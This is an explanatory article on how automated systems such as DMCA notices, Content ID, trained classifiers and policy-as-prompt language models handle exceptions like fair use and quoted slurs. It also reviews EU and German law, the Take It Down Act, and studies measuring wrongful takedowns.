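# Contextual exceptions in automated enforcement of copyright and content rules

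## How automated enforcement works and where exceptions come in

Automated enforcement is the use of software to find online material that breaks a rule and act against it, for instance by removing it or redirecting the money it earns. The rule may be a law, such as copyright, or a platform's own policy, such as a ban on hate speech. Platforms and rights holders rely on software because no staff could handle the volume. Google Search processed over five billion copyright removal requests in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. Van der Sar (2026) reported a record year for YouTube's matching system in *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*.

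Many of these rules have exceptions, which are circumstances in which a rule permits material it would otherwise prohibit. US copyright law, for example, permits some unlicensed copying as "fair use", which courts judge case by case from factors such as the purpose of the copying. A hate speech policy may permit a slur in a news report. Over-enforcement means acting against material that a rule, read with its exceptions, permits. It is usually called over-removal when the material is removed.

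Two hypothetical cases help show how the main mechanisms differ. In the first, a critic uploads a ten-minute review of a two-hour film. The review includes a 20-second clip with its original sound, and the critic spends the next minute analyzing the scene. In the second, a woman writes a post with the slur spelled out, "A man on the bus called my neighbor a ___ this morning. Nobody should have to hear that word." If a court would find the clip to be fair use, and the platform bans slurs but lets people quote one to condemn it, then the system should take no action against either the video or the post.

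### A DMCA notice

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law of 1998, shields a site that hosts users' uploads from paying damages for their infringements. In return the host must take infringing material down when a copyright owner complains. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* sets out the procedure:

1. The owner or an agent sends the host a notice that identifies the work and the place where the copy sits. The notice includes a statement of good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law authorizes the use.
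2. The host removes the material "expeditiously" and tells the uploader.
3. An uploader who thinks this was a mistake can send a counter-notice, under penalty of perjury and with a name, an address and consent to be sued in federal court.
4. The host restores the material 10 to 14 business days later, unless the sender reports having filed a lawsuit.

Software can do the searching and the sending, and TorrentFreak put the 2025 surge at Google down to automated reporting.

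The sender of a notice can consider an exception before sending it, or the uploader can raise one in reply. The law does not require the host to rule on it. In *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp.* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered how much the sender has to do. The case concerned a 29-second home video of two small children dancing to a Prince song. An assistant at Universal had searched YouTube for Prince's music and picked out videos in which the song was recognizable and was the focus. His guidelines did not mention fair use. The judges held that a sender must consider fair use before sending a notice. But the duty is limited, because an honest belief that the use is not fair is enough, even if a court would have reached the opposite conclusion. The judges left open how this standard applies when a program sends notices by the thousand.

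So if the studio sends a notice about the film review, the host takes the review down for at least ten business days, even if the critic replies within the hour. A host may do more than the law requires. YouTube sometimes asks senders to confirm that they have considered exceptions, and leaves the video up if they do not answer adequately. In the second half of 2023, it left up 0.42 percent of the videos reported through its public web form for this reason. The DMCA procedure covers copyright, so it does not apply to the bus post, where nobody's copyright is at stake.

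### Content ID

Content ID is a private system that YouTube runs alongside the DMCA. According to YouTube's *How Content ID works*, it is open only to owners of exclusive rights in a substantial body of material that people often upload. These owners give YouTube reference files, which are copies of their films or recordings, along with title and ownership details. Software turns each file into a digital fingerprint and checks new uploads against the collection.

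*Algorithmic content moderation*, a 2020 primer by Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, explains how hashing is used to recognize copies of a work. A cryptographic hash, a string computed from a file, changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it can't match a picture that someone has cropped or watermarked. A perceptual hash records features that people notice, such as corners in an image or the frequencies in a sound over time. Similar files then get similar strings, and an altered copy still matches. Because the technique is meant to recognize a work however it has been altered, a better perceptual hash will find more of the clips inside reviews and parodies, which exceptions may protect, as well as more of the pirated copies.

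After a match, Content ID applies a policy that the owner has set in advance, using rules that YouTube's *What are policies?* calls "if-then" rules. YouTube's *Upload and match policies* lists the conditions an owner can use: whether the sound, the picture or both matched, how much of the uploaded video or the reference file matched (by length or share), and where the viewer is. If the conditions hold, Content ID places a claim that blocks the video, monetizes it (runs ads and pays the owner, who sometimes shares the revenue with the uploader) or tracks its viewing figures. If the owner sets no policy, YouTube's default is to monetize in all countries.

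Owners cannot set conditions based on the purpose of the use. Zack, a YouTube product manager, explained in an early post, *Content ID and Fair Use*, that the system "can't identify context", so owners get length and proportion as a proxy. In her example, Content ID might treat a video of a baby dancing to a minute of a pop song exactly the same as a recorded university lecture on copyright law that plays the same minute. According to YouTube's 2026 guidance, automated systems still cannot decide fair use, and an uploader has to raise it in a dispute. The claimant, not YouTube, makes the first decision on that dispute.

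There is one earlier point at which a person could consider fair use. An owner can add a "route for review" rule, which keeps a claim inactive until someone has looked at it. YouTube's *Route claims for manual review* gives the example of an owner who claims automatically when more than half of a video matches and reviews the rest by hand. But the owner decides whether to add the rule, and the trigger is again the amount of matching material. YouTube attributed over 99 percent of claims in the second half of 2023 to automated detection, but that figure doesn't show how many of them an owner checked before they took effect.

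The clip makes up 3.3 percent of the critic's video and about 0.3 percent of the film. Under the default policy, a match brings a claim, the review stays up, and the studio collects the ad revenue. If the studio claims only videos in which at least 10 percent matches, the review isn't claimed. Neither is a ten-minute compilation that includes the clip without commentary, but a one-minute review that uses the whole clip would be. A video's format can also override the owner's policy. YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* explains that a vertical video of between one and three minutes is blocked while any claim on it is active. If the critic recut the review as a two-minute vertical video, it could be blocked under a policy that was only meant to run ads.

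Copyright claims can harm users even when their videos aren't blocked. YouTube reports that owners chose to monetize over 90 percent of claims in the second half of 2023. In *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online*, Grosse Ruse-Khan (2020) argues that the debate over blocking has drawn attention away from users whose work earns money for somebody else. If a review is fair use, the studio that claims it has no right to that money, and the claim is over-enforcement even though viewers can still watch the video.

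The bus post is text, so Content ID has nothing to compare it with. But matching is also used to enforce rules other than copyright. Gorwa and colleagues recount that after the 2019 mosque attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, Facebook fingerprinted about 800 versions of the attacker's video and blocked some 1.2 million copies at upload within a day. A news report that showed a few seconds of that footage to condemn it could also match.

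### A trained classifier

A classifier handles material that has no earlier copy on file. An earlier, cruder method is a list of banned words. A list catches the bus post because it contains a banned word, but it misses the contextual clues that make a word acceptable in one sentence and not in another. Current classifiers learn from examples. People follow a written definition to label a large set of posts, with labels such as "offensive" or "not offensive", and a training program adjusts the model until its outputs fit the labels.

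The model then gives each new post a score, often between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the post resembles those that people labeled offensive. The operator sets a threshold for removal. If the threshold is 0.8, a post that scores 0.85 comes down and one that scores 0.75 stays up. The operator can also have a person review posts that score in a middle range, called a review band.

No step in this sequence checks whether an exception applies, so the model can learn exceptions only from the labels. The bus post may score low if the labelers marked condemning quotations as permitted, the training set held plenty of them, and the model takes account of the surrounding sentences. If the labelers saw the slur and clicked "offensive", the model will tend to repeat their decision. A reviewer can't tell from the score alone, because a post that attacks someone and a post that reports an attack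 can both score 0.85. When a platform announces a new exception, the scores still reflect the old rule until somebody relabels examples and retrains the model.

A hate speech classifier would most likely not flag the film review, since nothing in it resembles hate speech. One could instead train a classifier on examples of fair and unfair copying, but a court also weighs factors that are not in the video, such as the effect on the market for the film.

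### A language model that reads the policy

The newest of the four mechanisms, policy-as-prompt, replaces most of the labeled examples with a policy that the operator writes in ordinary language. For each item, a program sends a language model the policy, the item, and any context the operator chooses to include, such as the post the item replies to. The model returns a verdict, sometimes with a reason or the number of the clause it applied, and the program acts on the verdict.

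Here the exception can be an explicit part of the decision. If the policy reads "Do not post slurs. Quoting a slur in order to report or condemn it is allowed", the model has the second sentence in its prompt when it assesses the bus post, and the right answer is to leave the post up. The exception can be changed by editing that sentence. Experiments are needed to test whether models apply such exceptions reliably, since including them in the prompt does not guarantee it.

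This design limits the model in two ways. The model cannot reliably apply an exception that the operator left out of the policy, however obvious it would seem to the person who wrote the rule. It also works only from what the program sends. Given a transcript of the film review and a note that seconds 140 to 160 match a studio's film, it could reasonably infer that the clip serves criticism. Without the note, it might not detect that the review contains a clip from someone else's film, so a language model used for copyright enforcement needs a matching system to run first. The transcript also does not show whether the critic has a license or whether the studio still owns the film.

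### Correct matches and correct enforcement

A system can correctly identify a work, image or words in the material and still be wrong to act on the match. Whether enforcement is correct also depends on who holds the rights and which exceptions apply, and the match does not establish either.

A correct match can still lead to a wrong claim if the claimant doesn't own the material. YouTube describes a news channel that supplied Content ID with a reference containing footage of a Mars rover. The footage came from NASA, the US space agency, and was in the public domain, meaning that nobody held copyright in it. Content ID then placed claims on other channels that used the same footage, including NASA's own. YouTube forbids such references in its *Best practices for references*, which tells owners to exclude public domain material and embedded third-party footage, but a fingerprint doesn't show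 whether they have done so.

The dispute in *Lenz* was only about the exception. Both sides agreed that the song was Prince's and that Universal owned the rights, so better matching would not have helped. A person did the matching in that case, but human review does not account for exceptions if the reviewer's instructions are to look for a recognizable song.

The same gap exists in moderation. A word list that flags the bus post has correctly detected a slur, and a company that reports its software's accuracy at detecting slurs may be counting such matches as correct whether or not the posts break its rules.

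### Counting the errors

Four measures describe how often a system makes mistakes. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts, 50 break the rule once its exceptions are applied.

| | Break the rule | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 912 | 922 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

- The *base rate* is the share of all posts that really break the rule: 50 of 1,000, or 5 percent.
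- *Precision* is the share of flagged posts that really break it: 40 of 78, or 51 percent.
- *Recall* is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags: 40 of 50, or 80 percent.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of permitted posts that the system flags: 38 of 950, or 4 percent.

Precision is different from the false positive rate, though people often confuse them. This system flags only one permitted post in 25, yet nearly half of the posts it flags are permitted, because permitted posts far outnumber those that break the rule. If *b* is the base rate (the share of posts that break the rule), *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then precision equals *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). With the same 80 percent recall and 4 percent false positive rate, but a base rate of only 1 percent, precision drops to about 17 percent, which means about five in six flags are wrong.

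An overall false positive rate can also hide how often a system wrongly flags exceptions. Suppose that 10 of the 950 permitted posts quote a slur to condemn it, and that the system flags 9 of them. The false positive rate is 90 percent for those 10 posts and about 3 percent for the other 940, so the overall rate is still only 4 percent.

These figures depend on how the people checking the results label each post. If they forget the exception and count the ten condemning posts as violations, the nine that were flagged move from the "permitted" column to the "break the rule" column. Measured precision then rises from 51 to 63 percent and measured recall from 80 to 82 percent, even though the system has not changed and the same nine people are still wrongly flagged.

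## Deciding which exceptions a machine can check

The builder first lists the rule's exceptions, then asks what someone would have to know to apply each one. The answers fall into four groups.

| What one has to know | Example of an exception | Where the answer lies |
|---|---|---|
| A fact in the material | The clip is shorter than a set limit | In the upload, compared with the original |
| A fact in a record | The copyright has expired, or the uploader has a license | In a register, a contract or a publication date |
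| A fact about speaker and audience | A member of the insulted group uses the slur among friends | Outside the post, often known only to the people involved |
| A value judgment | A parody does not substitute for the song it mocks | In no single place, because someone has to weigh reasons |

Facts that a program can measure in the material, such as the length of a match, are the easiest to check. To judge meaning, such as whether a sentence condemns the slur it contains, the program has to interpret the text.

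A program can look up a fact in a record if the record exists and the program can find the right entry. The publication date is sometimes enough to show that a copyright has expired, since in 2026 US copyright no longer covers any book or film published before 1931. For works published between 1931 and 1963, somebody also has to search the renewal records, because copyright lapsed early if the owner failed to renew it. Other countries count the years differently. Licenses are even harder to check because most are private contracts. A studio's legal department may not know that its marketing department sent a clip to reviewers.

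Reclaimed slurs show why facts about the speaker and audience are difficult for a machine to check. Members of a group sometimes adopt a word that others use to insult them, so the same sentence can be friendly from one person and abusive from another. A user's profile may contain clues, but many people have good reasons to leave out their ethnicity or sexuality, and EU data protection law restricts the processing of such information. Asking every user for it would create a serious privacy risk.

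Knowing all the facts does not remove the need for value judgments. For example, two people who have watched the same parody and seen the same sales figures can disagree about whether it competes with the original.

Most real exceptions need more than one of these, so it is better to classify each question within an exception than the exception as a whole. A system can then answer the easy questions automatically and determine whether any others still matter.

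### The film review and the bus post

For the film review, software can measure the 20-second clip and its share of the film. Records would show whether the studio still owns the film and whether the critic has a license. The critic's identity makes little difference, although under some laws it matters whether the critic earns money from the video. A reader could judge the critic's purpose from the transcript, which shows the critic spending a minute analyzing the scene. The review's effect depends on whether it could replace the film for any viewer. That is a value judgment, but an easy one here, since few people would accept 20 seconds in place of two hours.

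A word list can find the slur in the bus post. The evidence that the writer is condemning it is in the post's second sentence, and no outside record is relevant. The platform's policy lets anyone quote a slur to condemn it, so the system does not need to know who the writer is.

Small changes to the post make it much harder to judge. Suppose the neighbor replies, "This old ___ is fine, thanks for asking." Her reply doesn't condemn the word, and whether the policy permits it depends on who she is and whom she is talking to. Or suppose the original writer had added, "I would never call her that, even if everyone knows it's true." Someone would then have to judge whether the post reports an insult or repeats it.

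### Fair use before a notice

US copyright law leaves more to judgment than most platform policies do. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors that a court must consider when it decides whether a use is fair:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
- the nature of the copied work, with more protection for fiction than for fact and for unpublished than for published work;
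- the amount and substantiality of the part copied, compared with the whole work;
- the effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on its value.

Software can measure how much of a work was copied, but that is only part of the third fair use factor, and two Supreme Court decisions show that the amount alone doesn't determine whether a use is fair. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), a magazine had quoted about 300 words, or 0.15 percent, of Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir of roughly 200,000 words. The magazine lost, partly because it had taken what the Court regarded as the heart of the book. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the Court held that recording entire television programs at home to watch later was fair use. No limit on the share copied would produce both results, because any limit that permits 100 percent also permits 0.15 percent.

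Assessing the fourth factor requires evidence from outside the upload. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a case about a rap parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court said that lost sales count as harm under copyright law if people buy the parody instead of the original, but not if they stop buying the original because the parody made it look ridiculous. The drop in sales looks the same in either case, so even a system with perfect sales data would need information about why people stopped buying.

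In the film review, the critic's purpose favors fair use, though any ad revenue weighs somewhat against it. The nature of the work favors the studio, because a feature film is highly creative. The amount favors the critic unless those 20 seconds give away the ending. A harsh review may reduce the studio's ticket sales, but not by substituting for the film.

*Lenz* requires the sender of a DMCA notice to consider fair use before sending it, but not to reach the right answer. The Ninth Circuit's first version of the opinion, from September 2015, suggested how software might satisfy this duty. A program might send notices automatically when the video and audio both matched the same work and nearly the whole upload consisted of that work. People would review the rest. The judges deleted this passage when they amended the opinion in March 2016, so it has no legal force. The design is still sensible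 because the program would only have to pick out uploads where fair use is unlikely, rather than judge fair use itself. The film review would go to a person because the clip is only a small part of it. Ownership and licenses would still need a separate check.

### Article 17 and the ruling on filters

The EU puts more of the burden on platforms. Under Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), a platform that organizes and promotes large amounts of users' uploads for profit is itself liable for unlicensed copies. To avoid liability, it must show that it made "best efforts" to get a license and to keep out specific works whose owners had supplied the necessary information. It must also act quickly on notices and try to stop the same works from returning. Services less than three years old with a turnover below 10 million euros have lighter duties.

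The same article makes keeping lawful uploads available a stricter duty than blocking infringing ones. Platforms must try to block infringing copies, but their cooperation with copyright owners "shall not result in the prevention of the availability" of lawful uploads. Every member state must also let users rely on exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche. All six exceptions depend on what the user is doing with the work, which fingerprint matching cannot detect.

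Poland asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul the blocking duties. In its *Judgment in Case C-401/19 Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the court agreed that the directive in effect forces platforms to filter uploads and that filtering limits users' freedom of expression. It repeated an earlier holding that a filter is incompatible with that freedom if it might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful material. A filter that is right in one country can also be wrong in another because, according to the part of the judgment reproduced in IPPT's *CJEU* (2022), exceptions vary between member states and some works are in the public domain only in certain countries.

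The judges nevertheless upheld Article 17 because of its safeguards. The most important for a system's designer is that nobody can require a platform to block material if the platform would need to make an "independent assessment", including of exceptions, to find it unlawful. According to the official summary, *Republic of Poland v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2022), the court accepted that this limit means a platform will sometimes be able to keep out unlicensed material only after the owner has notified the platform.

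Brieske and Peukert, in *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect*, read the ruling together with guidance from the European Commission and conclude that upload filters may block only "manifestly" infringing material. The signs of manifest infringement include the length of the upload, the share of it that matches, and how far the user has altered the work, all of which can be found in the material itself. On this reading, a filter must leave alone any upload that might be a parody, but it does not have to recognize parodies. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, gives a similar reading in *What happens next with upload filters in the EU* but notes that the legal scholar Martin Husovec has questioned whether filters can work as the court prescribed.

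Brieske and Peukert also describe a consensus that no available technology could meet the legal standard for judging whether an upload is lawful. That was in 2022, before policy-as-prompt systems were common, and only experiments can show how much language models have changed this.

None of this helps the writer of the bus post, who relies on an exception in the platform's own policy. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to have due regard to users' fundamental rights when they enforce their terms, but it sets no test for quoted slurs.

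### Germany's presumably permitted uses

Germany had written a numerical version of this approach into law nine months before the ruling. Its *Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz* (2021), an act on the copyright liability of upload platforms, creates a category of "presumably permitted uses". If an automated system would otherwise block such an upload, the platform must keep it online until the end of any complaint procedure. An upload qualifies if it contains less than half of another person's work, combines that part with other content, and either counts as a minor use or has been flagged by the uploader as legally permitted. Images are exempt from the one-half limit, so a meme that uses a whole image can qualify.

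A use is minor if it earns no more than insignificant income and stays within these limits:

- 15 seconds of a film or other moving images;
- 15 seconds of an audio track;
- 160 characters of a text;
- 125 kilobytes of a photograph or graphic.

When a filter is about to block an upload containing an extract too long to count as minor, the platform has to tell the uploader that the owner wants it blocked, explain that the use needs a legal basis such as the exception for quotation or parody, and let the uploader flag it as permitted. If the match comes only after the video is online, the video is presumed to be permitted for 48 hours even without a flag.

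The presumption is rebuttable, meaning that it holds until someone shows otherwise. The numerical limits determine only how the platform treats an upload in the meantime, so a 10-second extract can still infringe and a two-minute one can be lawful. The platform must tell the owner about the upload at once, and the owner can complain and get a decision from an impartial person within a week. The platform must also pay the author a reasonable amount for uses presumed to be permitted.

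Owners have two ways around the presumption. If the owner asks and supplies the necessary details, the presumption does not cover films or live sports until their first public showing is over. A "trustworthy" owner can also have an upload blocked immediately, while the complaint is pending. To use this "red button", as commentators call it, the owner must declare after human review that the use is not permitted and seriously harms the work's commercial value. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Implementation of Art. 17 DSM Directive into German National Law*, the act does not define who counts as trustworthy.

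#### The 20-second clip

The critic's clip is far less than half of the film, and the review combines it with the critic's own commentary, but at 20 seconds it exceeds the 15-second limit for both picture and sound. If the filter catches the clip at upload, the platform has to let the critic flag it as a quotation. If the critic does so, the review goes online, and a studio that disagrees then has to complain. Otherwise, the platform blocks the review. Cutting the clip to 15 seconds would make the flag unnecessary only if the review earned next to nothing, so a professional critic would have to flag a clip of any length.

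These rules govern blocking, which the act defines as removing content or disabling access to it. They do not cover a Content ID claim that leaves the review online but diverts its ad revenue.

A variation shows that even a numerical rule needs interpretation, which a program can't supply by counting seconds. Suppose a hobbyist joins 15-second clips from 40 films into a ten-minute video without adding any comment. Wolters Kluwer takes "other content" to include parts of other works, so the video is presumably permitted. Brieske and Peukert take it to mean content that no owner has registered with the filter, so a platform must block the video if all 40 films are registered.

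#### What the platforms did

Brieske and Peukert checked whether eight platforms had changed their public rules to comply with the act. They collected 514 documents in four rounds between July and November 2021, before and after the act took effect on August 1, and compared them with six of its duties. No platform fully met all six. Facebook came closest, fully meeting two and partly meeting four, while Twitter met one and failed the other five.

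The changes the researchers found mostly favored copyright owners. TikTok opened a form for owners who wanted their works filtered, and YouTube gave more people access to one of its matching tools. No platform clearly described a way to flag a lawful use before it was blocked. During its pre-upload check, YouTube let uploaders assert that a matched video was lawful, but the researchers could not tell whether this put the video online. Facebook offered a similar option only after removal.

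The study covers only public documents from the first four months and involved no test uploads, so platforms may have had working flags that no help page mentioned. But an undocumented flag does little to help uploaders. Brieske and Peukert explain the pattern convincingly. A platform that filters too little can owe damages to copyright owners, while one that repeatedly blocks lawful uploads risks only a court order to stop, and only if a users' association sues.

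In *Mandate to overblock*, Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023) checked in 2022 whether 83,676 YouTube videos that had been online in 2019, from German and French channels, were still available. Of the videos that had disappeared for reasons other than privacy settings, they classed 64 percent in Germany and 40 percent in France as probably related to copyright. They consider Germany's earlier adoption of Article 17 the most plausible explanation.

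The evidence for that is weak. YouTube labeled only eight videos as removed for copyright. The researchers inferred the rest from categories such as music and film, so the gap could partly reflect the kinds of videos Germans and French people had uploaded. Timing is a bigger problem, because the videos disappeared over three years and, by the study's own dates, the German law took effect less than four months before the French one. The figures also don't distinguish lawful videos from infringing ones, so they cannot show whether the German limits protected anyone.

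### A 48-hour deadline for intimate images

German law keeps a doubtful upload online during a dispute, but the US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove the material first. The act covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including AI-generated ones. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the image and any identical copies it knows of. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation.

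An image does not show whether the person in it consented, so the TAKE IT DOWN Act accepts the requester's word in place of proof. For example, Playboy's instructions, *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, call for a signature, the location of the image, contact details and a brief good-faith statement that there was no consent. The act protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith, but gives the uploader no equivalent of a DMCA counter-notice.

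Exceptions appear mainly in the criminal part of the act, which punishes the person who publishes the image. Suppose a newspaper posts a photograph of a topless protester, who later asks the platform to take it down. The newspaper has probably committed no crime, because the offense does not cover what an adult voluntarily exposed in public, or matters of public concern. The platform's duty to remove images does not include those limits, so a platform that kept the photograph up for its news value would risk a penalty with no clear exception to protect it.

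Platforms have had to comply since May 19, 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcement that day and opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignored valid requests or had no procedure for them. It has also sent letters to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn photographs of clothed people into sexualized images, warning them that they appeared to lack a removal procedure. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which advises people whose platform missed the deadline. All these steps concern platforms that remove too little, and none of them shows how often platforms met the deadline or how many lawful images they removed to meet it.

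Fast removal encourages false requests. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) describes a case from April 2026 in which a false copyright notice briefly suppressed a news story about a search-optimization firm. The short deadline still has a strong justification, because nobody can recall an intimate image once thousands of people have copied it, while a platform can restore a photograph it removed by mistake.

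### Turning an exception into a number

A numerical exception is predictable. An amateur reviewer in Germany can trim a clip to 15 seconds before uploading it, whereas no particular length guarantees that a clip is fair use. A numerical exception is also easy to automate, since matching software already measures length, and it applies automatically to users who have never heard of it. A less discussed advantage is that outsiders can test compliance. A researcher could upload a hundred 14-second clips and count how many stay online, but would find it much harder to test whether a platform gives proper weight to parody.

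The main objection is that length is a poor indicator of purpose, especially for short works. A scholar who explains a haiku has to quote all of it. German copyright law allows this in a scholarly work, but because the quotation is more than half of the poem, it cannot qualify as "presumably permitted" even if it is flagged. Conversely, 15 seconds is enough to show almost any soccer goal, which may be all that most viewers want from the match. The lawmakers evidently anticipated some of this, since they exempted live broadcasts. But once the match is over, a fan account with no income could post every goal in a separate captioned clip and stay within the limit each time.

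People can also adapt to a fixed rule. If a platform replaced its exception for condemning a slur with one that software could check easily, such as permitting slurs inside quotation marks, the bus post would come down because its writer used none. Somebody who wanted to insult the neighbor would only have to add them. The German act deals with this kind of abuse by temporarily withdrawing the flag from users who repeatedly misuse it. It also temporarily excludes owners from the blocking procedures if they repeatedly claim public domain works, or other people's works, as their own.

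How much these errors matter depends on what happens to material that exceeds the limit. Under an owner's length rule in Content ID, a review that exceeds it receives a claim, which the critic has to dispute. Under the German act as written, a critic whose clip is five seconds too long only has to click once to flag it.

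## Measuring wrongful copyright claims and takedowns

Platforms publish figures on how many claims uploaders dispute and how often the uploaders win. These figures are a poor measure of over-enforcement because they leave out wrongful claims that uploaders never dispute. In one survey from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's list of over-removal studies (2015), only 34 percent of respondents said they would challenge a takedown they believed was a mistake. A better estimate requires checking cases whether or not anyone complained.

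One way to measure wrongful takedowns is expert review, in which people with legal training compare a random sample of real takedown notices with the material each notice targets. This gives an estimate of precision, the share of notices that were justified, but not of recall, the share of infringing copies that were reported, because the sample excludes copies that nobody reported. Reviewers will notice if a complaint about a song points to a film, but they usually can't tell whether the uploader has a private license.

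The other way is to upload test material whose legal status is already known and record what the system does. Uploads that anyone may use give a false positive rate, and uploads of protected works give recall. This test can't measure precision, because precision depends on the mix of the two, which the researcher chooses. It also can't include cases whose legal status is uncertain. An expert reviewer could flag a studio's notice against the ten-minute film review as a possible mistake, but the review would be a bad test upload because nobody can be sure it is fair use until a court rules.

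### A sample of 1,826 requests

The best-known expert review is by Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*. They used 288,675 notices from May to October 2013 held in Lumen, a public archive to which Google and a few other companies voluntarily send copies of the notices they receive. A single notice can list hundreds of links, so the researchers counted each removal request separately, for a total of about 108 million. Of these, 99.8 percent concerned Google's web search. The researchers drew 1,826 requests at random and, with a team of law students, examined each one by hand.

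They found that 28.4 percent were questionable, meaning that something about the request raised a clear doubt about its validity.

| Problem | Share of requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The request does not properly identify the work or the copy | 15.4% | The link leads to a page of search results that lists many files |
| The use may be fair | 7.3% | The target is a remix |
| The target is not the work named | 4.2% | A request about the singer Usher targets the film *The House of Usher* |
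| The complaint is not about copyright | 2.3% | The sender is really complaining about a trademark |

The rows add up to more than 28.4 percent because some requests had several problems.

Many of the mismatches came from crude keyword searches. An agent for the television network HBO, looking for copies of the series *Girls*, reported an episode of *New Girl*. The same agent, acting for the talk show *Real Time with Bill Maher*, reported the 280th page of results for the search "real estate agent". Software that compared the files would have avoided most of these errors.

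Better matching would not help with the possible fair uses, which were mostly mashups, remixes and cover versions, along with some ringtones, short excerpts and teaching materials.

Some errors in the sample hurt no one. About 70 percent of the requests targeted torrent sites and file search engines, which people often use for piracy, and only 0.3 percent targeted personal websites or blogs. In the full set of 108 million requests, one enforcement company, MarkMonitor, sent 57,555 about file-sharing sites that had shut down the year before. Those requests were careless, but removing dead links does little harm.

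On the other hand, the researchers probably missed some errors. They couldn't examine the targeted material for 26 percent of the requests, usually because it was no longer online, and they assumed these requests were valid unless something else suggested otherwise. If all the mismatches they found were among the pages they could still see, the mismatch rate for those pages was about 5.7 percent. Google also withheld some of the notices it had rejected, and these presumably included some of the worst.

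### Mistakes made by hand

Urban and colleagues drew a separate sample of 1,732 requests about Google Image Search and found 70.2 percent of them questionable. One woman in Sweden, whom the researchers call Ella Miller, sent 52.9 percent of the requests in the sample. None of her requests was a valid copyright complaint, and most were about forum posts she considered defamatory or abusive.

Without her requests, the questionable share was 36.8 percent, still higher than the share for web search. The most common problem was that the complaint wasn't really about copyright (15.1 percent), followed by possible fair use (11.6 percent) and doubts about who owned the work (6.1 percent). Another 2.9 percent did not properly identify the material, and 1 percent targeted works that were probably in the public domain.

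Professional agents using software sent the overwhelming majority of the web search requests, while individuals and small businesses, apparently without automated detection, sent most of the image requests. Notices sent without software therefore aren't necessarily more accurate. The two groups were policing different kinds of works, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of automation, but it suggests that automation isn't the only source of bad notices.

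The image requests were also more likely to affect ordinary people. Excluding Miller, 24.6 percent targeted social media and 15.6 percent targeted personal websites or blogs.

### Whether "questionable" means wrong

News coverage turned these results into the claim that almost 30 percent of takedown requests are faulty. Two critical responses followed, both right about some things. In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate*, Madigan and Hartline call the study a policy piece presented as independent research. A longer blog post, Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection*, makes many of the same points.

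Both point out that nearly all the data came from Google. The researchers had acknowledged this serious limit themselves, writing that their findings "cannot be extrapolated to the entire world of notice sending". Google did not give Lumen the notices it received for YouTube. A notice to a search engine also has a milder effect than a notice to a host, since it removes a link but leaves the page online. The 28.4 percent figure therefore describes requests to one search engine in 2013, not DMCA notices in general.

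A random sample's precision depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the population, so Madigan and Hartline's further objection, that 1,826 requests is a tiny part of 108 million, fails. For a share *p* in a sample of *n*, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,826 requests, it is at most 2.3 percentage points. For the 4.2 percent of requests that were mismatches, it is about 0.9 points, which puts the true share between roughly 3.3 and 5.1 percent, or 3.6 to 5.5 million requests.

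The strongest complaint concerns the word "questionable", which covers everything from a request aimed at the wrong film to one with an imprecise link. Nova Southeastern University's post objects that the study groups clerical errors with abuse. Both responses also criticize the fair use category on the grounds that mashups, remixes and covers are not automatically fair. This is correct, and a cover normally requires a license for the song. But Urban and colleagues did not say that the flagged uses were fair. They said they could not do a full fair use analysis, and that the questionable requests could not be called "categorically invalid without further investigation". The 7.3 percent is best read as the share of requests that a person should have checked for fair use before sending.

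The critics' remaining evidence is that Google complied with about 97.5 percent of requests. This would suggest that the requests were valid if someone at Google had compared each target with the work. Karaganis doubted that anyone had. In an interview quoted in Search Engine Land's *Columbia University researchers claim 28% of Google’s URL takedown requests are invalid*, he described "notice sending robots talking to notice receiving robots", with nobody looking at the content. The compliance rate could be high because the requests were good or because Google's software approved nearly everything.

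Finally, Google helped fund the study, and TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* noted that the study's conclusions were close to Google's position. The researchers disclosed the gift and said neither of their funders had directed the work or reviewed the results before publication. They also offered their coded data to anyone who asked, which is hard to reconcile with Madigan and Hartline's description of the datasets as secret.

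The researchers had already answered most of these points in the original report, which they revised in 2017. Copyright Evidence's *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)* records a journal version of the quantitative work from the same year. The mismatch rate is the study's safest figure for someone judging a system, though Madigan and Hartline suspect that some pages had changed between the notice and the review.

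### Notice volume in 2026

The study describes conditions that have since changed. In 2013 the archive received fewer than 600,000 requests a day. Google Search received about 16 million a day in 2026, about 27 times as many. Van der Sar, in *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*, counted 5.25 billion reported links between January 1 and November 28, 2026, and 21.3 billion since Google's records began. Google's public report had shown no new figures since early May, so he used the raw data that Google still offers for download.

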